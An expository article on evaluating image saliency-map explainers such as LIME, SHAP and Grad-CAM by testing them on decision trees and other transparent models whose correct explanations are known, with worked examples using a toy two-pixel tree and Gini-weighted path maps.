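# Using decision trees to test explanation methods for images

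## Why saliency maps are hard to check, and how a decision tree helps

A saliency map shows which pixels of an image most affected a model's output. If a neural network labels a breast scan "malignant", the saliency map might have a bright patch in one corner, and a doctor would take that patch to be the reason for the label. Methods that produce these maps belong to explainable AI, a field that developed because neural networks use more calculations than any person can follow. The maps are hard to check because nobody has the correct map for a neural network to compare them with. One way around this is to test the methods on a decision tree, a much simpler model whose every step a person can read.

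A saliency map displays an attribution, a set of numbers that give how much each input feature contributed to the model's output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution for a model F and an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x) relative to a baseline input x′. Saying that a pixel contributed to an output assumes that the output would have been different without it, and the baseline defines what "without it" means. For object recognition, they suggest an all-black image as the baseline. In a saliency map, the features are pixels, and each aᵢ is shown as the brightness or colour of one spot.

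### How explainers produce a map

An explainer is a method that produces an explanation of a model's output. Four kinds are common for images. Gradient methods compute how steeply the score for a class changes when each pixel changes slightly, and draw the size of that slope. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied them to a large image network. Class activation maps, from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), take the grids of activity in a network's last convolutional layer (a layer that scans for local patterns), add them up with weights for the class, and enlarge the result to the size of the image. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides the image into patches of similar pixels called super-pixels, greys out random selections of them, and fits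 a weighted sum to the model's outputs, so that each patch gets a coefficient. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), gives each feature its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This value is the average change in the expected output when the feature's value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known.

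The best known of the many variants is probably Grad-CAM, a class activation map. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it as getting its weights by averaging gradients over each grid.

These methods have different requirements for the model. LIME and the general form of SHAP only need to run it on altered inputs. Gradient methods need an output that changes smoothly with the input, and class activation maps work only on networks with convolutional layers, as Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026) note in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*. A decision tree has no convolutional layers, and its output jumps at certain values and stays flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A test on a tree can therefore show a good deal about LIME and SHAP but nothing directly about Grad-CAM.

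### Why a convincing map can be wrong

People tend to trust a saliency map when it highlights what they would have looked at themselves, but a map can match the viewer's expectations without matching what the model used. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that illustrates this problem. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The correct map for this classifier highlights the snow, even though a false map highlighting the animal's muzzle would look far more sensible.

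A map can also go wrong by depending on the image and hardly at all on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputing the maps at each stage. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same. They also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

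Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the image. In its maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights. The rank correlation with the original map, counting positive and negative values separately, fell to zero almost at once, but anyone judging by eye would have missed this change.

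In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) question how much this proves, because the standard image collections mostly show a single centred object. A random network may respond to the object because there is nothing else to respond to, and the correct map for the trained network also highlights the object, so the two maps can match even when the explanation method works correctly. Yona and Greenfeld set up other tasks, such as deciding whether the bottom half of a handwritten digit is missing, and on these the Guided Backpropagation maps did differ between trained and random networks. This shows that the method does not ignore the model altogether. But the randomisation test still seems rather weak, because a method can pass it and mark the wrong pixels. Yona and Greenfeld could tell which maps were right only because they had designed some of the tasks so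 that high accuracy required attention to one particular object.

### Why explainers disagree

Explainers can produce different maps for the same prediction, so the lack of a correct map may matter more. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work, and 21 said they often met disagreements between methods about the same prediction. The team then measured the disagreement. For an image network, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) was 0.001, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose form of SHAP, was 0.90. The two figures aren't directly comparable because LIME and KernelSHAP ranked a modest number of super-pixels, while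 the gradient methods ranked every pixel.

Practitioners have no good way to choose between explanation methods. In a follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues found that in 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

Part of the reason for the disagreement is mathematical. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular explainers, including LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, all fit a simple linear model to the complicated one in some neighbourhood of the input. They differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the misfit. Plain gradients use only tiny changes to the image, LIME uses images with whole patches missing, and Integrated Gradients uses faded versions of the image, from the baseline up to full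 strength. A nonlinear model can behave quite differently across these neighbourhoods. Han and colleagues prove, in what they call a no-free-lunch theorem, that however well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its error is at least as large as the overall gap between the model and the linear models.

An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows that two exact methods can disagree without any error in either. The model is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between the two points, where x₁ is always the smaller number, so it gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley calculation changes one number at a time. Raising either number alone leaves the minimum at 0, so whichever number rises last gets the credit for bringing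 the output up to 1. Averaged over the two orders, each number gets one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

They also report that every experimental check they could think of failed to separate three possible causes of an unexpected result: odd behavior in the model, odd behavior in the explainer, and side effects of altering the image. A transparent model, one whose steps from input to output a person can read directly, helps by ruling out the first cause.

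### How a decision tree works

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one feature of the input with a fixed number, called the threshold, such as whether a particular pixel is brighter than 0.5. The answer determines which test comes next. The first test is at the root, each branching point is a node, and the tests end at a leaf, which holds the output. The route from root to leaf is the input's path. Different inputs can take different paths, and the calculation for each input depends only on the features tested along its path. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) apply a tree to images by flattening each image from a grid into one long list and treating each pixel as a separate feature.

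A training program builds the tree from labelled examples. At each node it tries out features and thresholds and keeps the test that best separates the labels. To do this it needs a measure of how mixed the labels in a node are, and that measure is the impurity. A standard choice is Gini impurity:

G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

Here p₁ is the share of the node's training examples with label 1, p₂ the share with label 2, and so on up to the last label, K. The impurity is the chance that two examples drawn at random from the node, with the first put back before the second draw, have different labels. A node with only one label has an impurity of 0. With two labels, the maximum is 0.5, at an even split. The program scores a test by how much it lowers impurity, which is the node's impurity minus the average impurity of the two groups the test creates, weighted by their sizes.

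Gini impurity suits trees that output categories. Trees that output numbers, called regression trees, normally use the spread of the values instead. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe their model as a regression tree but list Gini impurity as its criterion.

A made-up example, the two-pixel tree, illustrates this. Its figures are calculated from the definition below, not measured in an experiment. The images are 4 by 4 pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1. Only two of the sixteen pixels, A and B, affect the label, which is 1 if at least one of them is white and 0 if both are black. The four combinations of A and B are equally common in the training images. The tree tests A first, and tests B only if A is black.

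| A | B | Tests on the path | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A, then B | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | A, then B | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | A | 1 |

When A = 0 and B = 1, the tree tests A at the root. A is black, so the path continues to the test of B, which is white, and ends at a leaf with output 1. Both pixels are on the path. When A = 1 and B = 1, the path ends after the test of A because A is white, and the output is again 1. B is also white in this image, but the tree doesn't test it.

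At the root, three quarters of the training images have label 1, so G = 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. Testing A sends half the images to a leaf where every label is 1, with impurity 0, and the other half to a node where the labels are evenly split, with impurity 0.5. The average is 0.25, which is 0.125 lower than at the root. Testing B at the mixed node then lowers its impurity from 0.5 to 0. Testing B first would have lowered impurity at the root by the same amount and produced a tree with the same output for every image, so A comes first only because of how the tie was broken.

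### Two uses for a known answer

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues express the logic of the test in symbols. A model f turns an input x into an output f(x), and e_x is the true explanation of that output. For a neural network e_x is unknown, and an explainer supplies an estimate, ê_x. Fidelity, which some authors call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. The smaller the distance between e_x and ê_x, the higher the fidelity. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of maps for mammograms, takes faithfulness to mean that a map marks the pixels the classifier uses.

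Nobody can measure the distance to e_x, because e_x is unknown. Researchers therefore use a fidelity metric instead, a formula that does not need e_x. It usually involves altering the image and measuring how much the output changes. If a map has marked the right pixels, covering them should change the output more than covering others. But an image with patches blacked out may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

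The details of a test can change how good a saliency map looks, as recent work on breast MRI shows. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) covered patches of each scan in order of importance and scored how the network's confidence fell, with lower scores being better. When they painted the patches black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355. When they instead removed the patches from the network's internal computation, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. Grad-CAM looked nearly worthless in the first test and rather good in the second, although the network and the maps were the same. Poolpol and colleagues have sensible reasons for preferring the second procedure, but they have no true explanation to check that choice against.

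So the metrics need testing too, a task that Hedström and colleagues named meta-evaluation. In earlier attempts, their group and Tomsett and colleagues each listed conditions that a good metric should meet and checked whether existing metrics met them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that such a check is only as reliable as its conditions, and the two groups chose different ones.

A transparent model avoids this problem because we can read e_x directly from it. Lundberg and Lee remark that a simple model is its own best explanation, and a tree's path is about as direct a record of a calculation as possible. Whether the path is the only true explanation is open to dispute, and that doubt applies to everything based on it.

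Researchers can use the known answer to grade an explainer. They run LIME, for example, on the tree as if its structure were hidden, obtain ê_x, and compare it with e_x. They don't need a fidelity metric because they can measure the distance between the two directly. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2016 with trees that classified product reviews, counting how many of the words used by the tree each explainer recovered. When both pixels are white in the two-pixel tree, the path contains only A, so an explainer that put all its weight on B would fail, even though a white B is enough for an output of 1.

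The other use is to test a fidelity metric, which requires no explainer. The researcher gives the metric the true explanation in place of an estimate, so ê_x = e_x and the distance between them is zero. The metric should then return its best possible score, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues count any shortfall as an error of the metric. For the same image, the researcher would enter a map with all the weight on A and zero on the other fifteen pixels, and check whether it gets the best score. A metric that gave every map the best score would also pass, so the researcher still needs to test whether a passing metric gives wrong maps lower scores.

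## Early tests of explainers on transparent models, 2016 to 2021

Researchers tested explainers on models whose correct explanations were known well before anyone did so with trees trained on raw pixels. The early tests used product reviews, tables of numbers and artificial images, and they differ mainly in how complete the known explanation is. In some, the researcher knows only which features the model used, while in others the researcher knows which region of an image decided the output or how much each feature added to it.

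### Recovering the words a tree used

For their 2016 test on product reviews, Ribeiro and colleagues used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. From each set, they used 1,600 reviews to train classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and kept 400 for testing. The input was a "bag of words", which records which words a review contains but not their order.

Two of the classifiers, a decision tree and a sparse logistic regression, were simple enough to read. The regression adds up a weight for each word in the review and converts the sum into a probability ("sparse" means that most weights are zero). The team trained both models to use at most 10 words for any one review, which gave them a complete list of the words behind each prediction. They call this list the gold set.

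Each explainer then named up to ten words per review. For LIME, the team deleted words instead of greying out patches, used 15,000 shortened versions of each review, and gave more weight to those close to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues compared it with three other procedures:

- Parzen builds a smooth imitation of the whole classifier and picks the words for which the imitation's output changes most steeply.
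- The greedy procedure deletes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, then the next, until the prediction flips or ten words are gone.
- The random procedure picks ten words blindly.

The score was recall, the share of the gold words that the explainer named, averaged over the test reviews. LIME's recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both collections. Parzen's recall was low overall, which the team thought was probably because a classifier with so many possible input words is hard to imitate. The greedy procedure did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression and much worse on trees.

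The result for trees is more impressive than the result for logistic regression, because LIME fits a weighted sum, which a logistic regression already contains and a tree does not.

### Why removing one feature at a time fails

According to Ribeiro and colleagues, the greedy procedure did badly on trees because changing a single feature often has no effect on a tree's prediction. In the two-pixel tree, for example, suppose A and B are both white, so the output is 1. If we black out A, the tree tests B, which is white, and still outputs 1. If we restore A and black out B, the path ends after the test of A, and the output is again 1. Blacking out any of the other fourteen pixels has no effect either.

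Changing any one of the sixteen pixels therefore leaves the output the same, so the greedy procedure has to guess its first pick. It has a one in sixteen chance of picking A, the only pixel on the path. Once it guesses A or B, the next step works, because with one of them black the other decides the output. In a review with hundreds of words, the procedure may well use up ten guesses before it hits a word that matters in this way.

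Removing several features at once gets round the problem. Suppose LIME treats each pixel as its own patch and samples the four combinations of A and B equally often. The outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the weighted sum that fits them best is

output ≈ 0.25 + 0.5·A + 0.5·B

Pixel A gets 0.5 because the average output is 1 when A is white and 0.5 when it is black, and pixel B gets 0.5 for the same reason. The Shapley values relative to a black image are also 0.5 each, because whichever pixel turns white first raises the output from 0 to 1. Both explainers mark A, so both have a recall of 1.

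They also mark B, which the tree never tested for this image, and recall takes no account of that. Antoñanzas, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *teex*, which describes a software toolbox for grading explanations, point out that an explanation can get perfect recall by giving every feature some importance. They pair recall with precision, the share of the marked features that are correct, which is one half here. The F1 score combines the two:

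F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For this image it comes to 0.67. The ten-word limit in the LIME test restrained guessing, but if a tree had used three words, an explainer could list those three and seven wrong ones and still get perfect recall. Recall also ignores order, size and sign, so an explainer that ranked the least important word first, or treated a word of praise as a complaint, would score just as well.

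A tree can also test for a word that the review lacks, such as "boring", and take a different branch because it is absent. LIME only deletes words that are present, so it cannot give weight to an absent one. The two-pixel tree has the same problem when A is black and B is white. Both pixels are on the path, but blacking out A doesn't change the image. Ribeiro and colleagues don't say whether the gold set included absent words. LIME could hardly have recovered over 90% if it did, so they probably counted only words in the review, which is an easier task than recovering the whole path.

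"Why Should I Trust You?" used a different test for classifiers that nobody could read. It declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and labelled a prediction untrustworthy if deleting those features changed it. It then checked whether a simulated user, relying only on the explanation, would reach the same verdict. LIME again did best, including on a random forest, a model that combines many trees (here 1,000). But the test seems to favour LIME, because it labels predictions by deleting words and watching the output, which is also how LIME builds its explanations. The gold set does not depend on any explainer's method.

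### Classifiers built around a planted pattern

The next approach was to build classifiers specially for the test. The usual evaluations measured how well an explainer reproduced the black box's final decision, but an explainer can reproduce the decision and still give the wrong reason. For example, it might credit only B for the two-pixel tree's decision when both pixels are white. To address this weakness, Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, generated artificial classifiers whose reason for each decision is available by design. The generators, known as SENECA, cover tables, text and images.

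The teex toolbox's tutorial *Generating image data with g.t. saliency maps* describes the image version with concrete sizes. The program divides an image of 32 by 32 pixels into 64 square cells. It then creates a pattern of 4 by 4 cells, with about 40% of them red, green or blue and the rest black. Next it makes the images by colouring random cells on a black background and inserts the pattern into half of the images, in varying positions. Images with the pattern get the label 1 and the others get 0.

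The classifier scans the image for the pattern and outputs 1 if it finds a match in both shape and colour. The correct explanation is a mask the size of the image, in which the pattern's pixels are 1 and all others are 0. A researcher can compare an explainer's saliency map with the mask pixel by pixel. The block takes up a quarter of the image, so a map that marks every pixel has perfect recall but a precision of at most 0.25.

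This is a very different problem from explaining the two-pixel tree, where either white pixel was enough for an output of 1. Every coloured cell of the pattern has to be in place here, so covering any one of them breaks the match. Removing one cell at a time would find the pattern easily, although it was useless on the tree. Removing many at once would work much less well. If the pattern has six coloured cells and an explainer keeps each cell with a probability of one half, all six survive in an average of only one altered image out of 64, and the output for the rest is 0. An explainer's score on a pattern-matching classifier may therefore be a poor guide to its score on a tree.

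Two later papers criticise how little the mask contains. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023) notes that each image has a single pattern, so the test checks only whether the explanation is in the right place. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) objects that Guidotti leaves out how much each pixel counts. The second objection does not seem very serious for this classifier, since every coloured cell is equally necessary. It would matter for a model in which one pixel decides most cases and another decides a few.

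Images without the pattern are also a problem because their mask is entirely black, so calculating recall would require dividing by zero. A black mask also implies that no pixel mattered, which is an odd description of a classifier that had to search the whole image before it could output 0. The two-pixel tree also outputs 0 when A and B are both black, but its path lists the two pixels it checked.

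### Rules and slopes for tables

One of the SENECA generators for tables draws points from several clusters, trains a decision tree on them, and turns each point's path through the tree into a rule. In an example from Antoñanzas and colleagues, a point belongs to class 0 because feature c is above 0.111, a is above −0.015, and b is between 0.901 and 2.31. For the two-pixel tree with both pixels white, the rule would be "if A is above 0.5, output 1".

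A researcher can grade an explainer against such a rule in two ways. The first is to reduce the rule to a list with a 1 for each feature it uses and a 0 for every other feature, then calculate precision and recall. This list is the same kind of answer as the gold set in the LIME test. The second is to count how many of the explainer's thresholds fall within a chosen tolerance of the tree's. This is stricter, because an explainer may identify the right features but give the wrong thresholds.

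*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes another generator, which gives each feature a number. It generates a formula, which may include sines and cosines, and uses it to label the data. The correct explanation for a point is the formula's slope with respect to each feature, calculated at the nearest point on the boundary between the classes.

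Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, object that a feature's slope can have the opposite sign from its contribution. For example, if the output is x², then at x = −3 the feature adds 9 to the output compared with x = 0, but the slope is −6, because a small increase in x lowers the output. SHAP reports contributions, so a perfectly accurate SHAP explanation would have the wrong sign when judged against the slope. The objection is fairly damaging if the aim is to compare different kinds of explainers.

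Carmichael and Scheirer's own framework uses models whose output is a sum of separate terms, and it takes the value of each term as the correct contribution. When a term contains only one feature, that feature's contribution is exact. When features interact inside a term, only their joint contribution is known, so the framework compares it with the total the explainer gives to the group. Carmichael and Scheirer tested LIME, SHAP and three other explainers on thousands of artificial models and several real datasets. SHAP did best, but all five began to fail as the number of features and interactions grew.

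Grouping can hide how an explanation divides credit between interacting pixels, as the two-pixel tree shows. A and B interact, so they form a single term, which is worth 1 when both pixels are white. An explanation that gives each pixel one half has the right total, and so does one that gives everything to B. Carmichael and Scheirer add a second score for how closely the explainer's groups overlap with the model's, but it is 0.5 for both explanations here, so their framework could not tell the two apart.

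### Who is to blame for a bad score

A researcher could also train a neural network on images from the SENECA generators and compare its saliency maps with the masks. But unlike with the transparent classifier, the researcher would not know which cells the network uses. If it had learned to spot only two cells of the pattern, a correct map would mark only those two and score badly against the mask.

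When an explanation scores badly, nobody can be sure whether the explainer or the model is at fault. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem and raises it against SENECA, which he treats as a data generator. This is a little unfair to Guidotti, because a researcher who explains the classifier SENECA generates doesn't have this problem. teex's *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations* notes that SENECA was originally a way to generate such transparent classifiers.

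An experiment by Antoñanzas and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell what causes an explainer's low scores. They trained a neural network to recognise photographs of the kahikatea, a tree native to New Zealand, and ran six explainers on 40 photographs from the test set. They used outlines of the trees drawn by people as the correct answer. The F1 scores ranged from 0.15 for Grad-CAM to 0.26 for Integrated Gradients. The area under the curve ranged from 0.46 to 0.53, where a random ranking of the pixels would score 0.5.

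Antoñanzas and colleagues read the explainers' low scores as a sign that the network had not fully learned what the trees look like. That's plausible, as the network's F1 score for classifying the test photographs was only 0.65. But the explainers' scores would be just as low if the network had learned the trees well and the explainers had marked the wrong pixels.

Akhavan Rahnama reviews five ways of evaluating explanations, including randomisation tests and studies with human subjects, and finds the blame problem in all of them except tests on interpretable models. In those tests, the correct answer comes from the model being explained. He also gives the main reservation about such tests, that success on a simple model does not show that an explainer will succeed on a black box. A failure is probably more informative, since there is little reason to trust an explainer on a complicated model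 if it gets a simple one wrong.

### Measuring how much each feature counts

Knowing which features a model used is enough to calculate recall, but not to check the sizes in an attribution. In 2021 Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found a way to get the sizes from logistic regression. If P is the probability of a class, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and x₁ to xₙ are the feature values, then, leaving out a constant,

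log(P / (1 − P)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The left side is the log odds, another way of writing the probability. The right side is a sum with one term per feature, so wᵢxᵢ is the amount feature i added. The same approach works for naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies how likely each feature's value is in each class, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

Other researchers had used the weights alone as the correct answer. Akhavan Rahnama objects that the weights are the same for every input, while an explanation of a single prediction should depend on that input. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1 and the input is (0.5, 3). The first feature is twice as important by weight, but the contributions are 1 and −3, so the second feature counts three times as much for this input, and the predicted probability is about 0.12.

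The team compared three explainers on 20 tables of data: LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. For each prediction they ranked the features by the size of their contribution and calculated the rank correlation between the explainer's ranking and the correct one. They also repeated the experiment with three ways of rescaling the data. The averages for logistic regression were:

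| Rescaling | LIME | SHAP | Local permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised (mean 0, equal spread) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Min-max (smallest value 0, largest 1) | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Robust (median 0, scaled by the middle half) | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

SHAP came last with standardised data and first with the other two versions of the data. Rescaling hardly changed the models' classification accuracy, so model quality can't explain the reversal. For naive Bayes, the scores changed much less, and SHAP came last every time.

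Part of the explanation may be that the "correct" contributions depend on how the data are scaled. The product wᵢxᵢ measures a contribution relative to xᵢ = 0, and rescaling changes which original value becomes zero. Suppose ages in a table run from 20 to 60 with an average of 40. For a person aged 40, the contribution of age is zero if the data are standardised, but half the weight with min-max scaling, where 40 becomes 0.5. For a weighted sum like this one, SHAP measures contributions relative to the average, whatever the scaling. With min-max data, it can therefore disagree with the "correct" contributions just because it uses a different baseline.

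This can't be the full explanation, though. When the data is standardised, the two baselines coincide for numerical features, so SHAP should have done very well there, but it scored only 0.40. Whatever the cause, these averages are weak evidence that one explainer is better than another.

The result also depends on how the researcher compares an explainer's list of contributions with the correct one. Suppose the correct contributions are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). One explainer returns (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and another returns (0.9, 0.06, 0.04). The first is closer in value, with a distance of 0.14 against 0.53. But it swaps the top two features, so its rank correlation is 0.5, while the second keeps the correct order and scores 1. Akhavan Rahnama makes the same point with an example that doesn't quite work, because on recalculation all three of its measures favour the same explanation. He suggests rank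 correlation for tables, where people usually read the features in order of importance. For images, he thinks cosine similarity may be better, which compares the direction of two lists and ignores their overall size.

None of this carries over directly to a decision tree, because a tree's output is generally not a sum with one term per feature. The two-pixel tree is a counterexample. Its output is 0 when both pixels are black, and turning either one white raises it to 1. If the output were a term for A plus a term for B, turning both white would raise it to 2, but the tree outputs 1. A researcher can still see exactly which pixels the tree tested, but has to choose a rule for dividing the credit to say how much each one counted.

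## What flattening an image into pixels does to a tree's explanation

A researcher who wants to use a tree's path as the correct saliency map has to turn a list of tests into a picture. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did this for decision trees trained on images of 128 by 128 pixels. Their maps show a few isolated dots on an otherwise empty image, rather than the usual bright patch over an object. The dots mark the pixels the tree tested, but which pixels it tested depends heavily on how a tree treats a flattened image, and partly on chance.

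Flattening puts the rows of the image end to end, so the pixel in row r and column c, counting from 0, goes to place 128r + c in a list of 16,384 numbers. Its right-hand neighbour comes next, and the pixel below it comes 128 places later. A program can recover the image exactly by reversing the formula. But a tree doesn't use the order of the list. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the training program would grow the same tree with the pixels renamed, apart from how it broke ties. The tree would give the same outputs, even though a person would see only a jumble in the shuffled images.

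### Shapes on black and textured backgrounds

The team trained one tree on each of two artificial image collections. Each collection has 50,000 images for training and 2,000 for validation, which checks the model on images it did not see in training. The first collection, AIXI-Shape, shows circles, squares and crosses of a single brightness on a black background. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* introduced this collection, in which shapes have random sizes and positions and never overlap, and each image has at most two of each shape.

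The other collection, TXUXIv3, puts the same three shapes on textured backgrounds. The backgrounds come from an existing collection of 5,640 textures, so each appears in about nine images (*Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*). The brightness of the shapes also varies, according to the official dataset record, *TeXture Under eXplainable Insights* (2025). Miró-Nicolau and colleagues wanted both kinds of background because fidelity metrics often black out parts of an image, which looks natural on a black background and odd on a textured one.

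Each image has a number as its label, and the number depends only on how many of each shape the image contains. The formula, called ssin, is

label = ½·sin(π/2 · circles) + ¼·sin(π/2 · squares) + ⅙·sin(π/2 · crosses)

Taken literally, this has a strange consequence. The sine of π is zero, so two circles add nothing to the label, just like no circles at all. *A novel approach* states that the quantity inside each term must lie between 0 and 1, which a count of two breaks. Dividing the counts by two solves the problem:

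| Circles in the image | Circle term with the raw count | Circle term with the count halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |

The team probably halved the counts, since *A novel approach* mentions rescaling them for a simpler formula, but the fidelity study prints the formula with raw counts. The weights vary too. *A novel approach* uses 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, the three fractions divided by their sum, so that the highest possible label is 1.

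Whichever version the team used, a decision tree is poorly suited to the task. The label doesn't depend on where the shapes are, how big they are or what is behind them, but each test in the tree can only check whether one particular spot is bright. In AIXI-Shape, a bright spot shows that some shape covers it, but not which shape or how many others there are.

### Turning a path into a map

The usual importance scores for a decision tree describe the whole model, with one score per feature. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues needed a separate map for every image, so they wrote a short algorithm that follows the image from root to leaf and marks every pixel tested on the way. It weights each marked pixel by how much its test changed the impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels are. All other pixels get zero.

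Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, spell out the weights when they reuse the algorithm to test a different kind of metric. With G for Gini impurity, the weight of a test is

weight = | G(node that makes the test) − G(next node on the path) |

If the path tests the same pixel more than once, the algorithm adds the weights together. Repeated tests can occur with textured images, where a tree might check whether a pixel is above 0.2 and later whether it is above 0.6. They should be rare in AIXI-Shape, because each pixel is either background or shape and a single test can distinguish the two.

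The two-pixel tree shows how the weights work. Take an image where A is black and B is white, so that the tree tests A, then B, and outputs 1. With the Gini values calculated earlier for this tree, the weights are:

| Pixel tested | Gini before | Gini after | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The saliency map therefore has a faint dot at A, a bright dot at B and nothing anywhere else.

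Impurity rises at the first step. Learning that A is black rules out half of the images, all with label 1, which makes the label harder to predict. Testing A is still a good choice for the tree as a whole, because the other branch is pure and the average impurity over both branches falls, but this image took the branch where impurity rises. Counting a fall in impurity as positive, the changes would be −0.125 for A and +0.5 for B. The map uses absolute values, so it doesn't show that A made the prediction less certain and B made it more certain.

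A's weight also depends on the image. If A is white, impurity falls from 0.375 straight to 0, so A gets a weight of 0.375 and is the only dot on the map.

Even a decisive test can get no weight. Suppose 100 training images reach a node, and 25 of them have label 1. The test sends 20 images to one side, and 15 of those have label 1. For an image that goes that way, the likely label switches from 0 to 1. But Gini impurity is 0.375 for both a 25–75 split and a 75–25 split, so the weight is zero and the pixel doesn't show up on the map.

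Gini impurity also suits numeric labels poorly. It depends only on whether two labels differ, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.74 counts as much as the difference between 0 and 1. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, takes the size of the gap into account. Choosing between the two measures doesn't affect the shares in the two-pixel tree, because variance is exactly half the Gini impurity when the labels are 0 and 1. With ssin labels, which can take up to 27 values, the two measures can rank the pixels on a path differently.

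### Why the maps are scattered dots

Each test reads one pixel, so a path can't mark more pixels than it has tests. A well-balanced tree could give each of the 50,000 training images its own leaf with paths of at most 16 tests, and 16 pixels would be about a thousandth of the image.

The tree also can't recognise a shape that has moved. If a square shifts ten pixels to the right, it covers different places in the list, and what the tree learned about the old places doesn't carry over. A square 20 pixels wide can sit in 109 × 109 = 11,881 positions in an image of this size, and the tree also has to deal with many other sizes, two other shapes and up to five other objects in the picture. A convolutional network scans for the same local pattern everywhere, so once it has learned to detect a corner, it can detect one anywhere in the image.

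Chance affects which pixel the tree tests because neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. If each image has one 20 by 20 square in a random position, 400 of the 11,881 possible positions cover a given pixel well away from the edges, and 380 of those also cover the pixel next to it. The two pixels differ in only 40 positions, so they have the same brightness in 99.7% of images. When the training program compares them as candidates for a test, they will get almost the same score, and a handful of training images determines which one is chosen. The chosen pixel then gets all the weight on the map and its neighbour gets none.

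Suppose we add a third pixel, C, to the two-pixel example, and C has the same brightness as A in every training image. The program could test C instead of A at the root, and the tree would give the same output for every training image, though the map would now have a dot at C and nothing at A. Each map would be correct for its own tree, but we couldn't learn from either one whether A or C is more informative, because the two pixels are identical in the training images.

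The problem gets worse further down the tree. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used the default settings of the software library scikit-learn, which let a tree keep splitting until every leaf holds images with only one label, so many nodes near the bottom will hold very few images. When a node holds only two training images, with different labels, any pixel that differs between them separates them perfectly. With textured backgrounds, that could be almost any of the 16,384 pixels. These pixels all get the same score, and scikit-learn picks one at random.

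These arbitrary pixels can also be the brightest on the map. A test that separates two images with different labels lowers Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0, so its pixel gets a weight of 0.5. The first test in the tree splits all 50,000 training images, and because no single pixel predicts the label well, it may lower impurity by only about 0.01. The usual importance scores for a whole tree prevent this imbalance by multiplying each change in impurity by the share of training images that reached the node, but the path algorithm does not.

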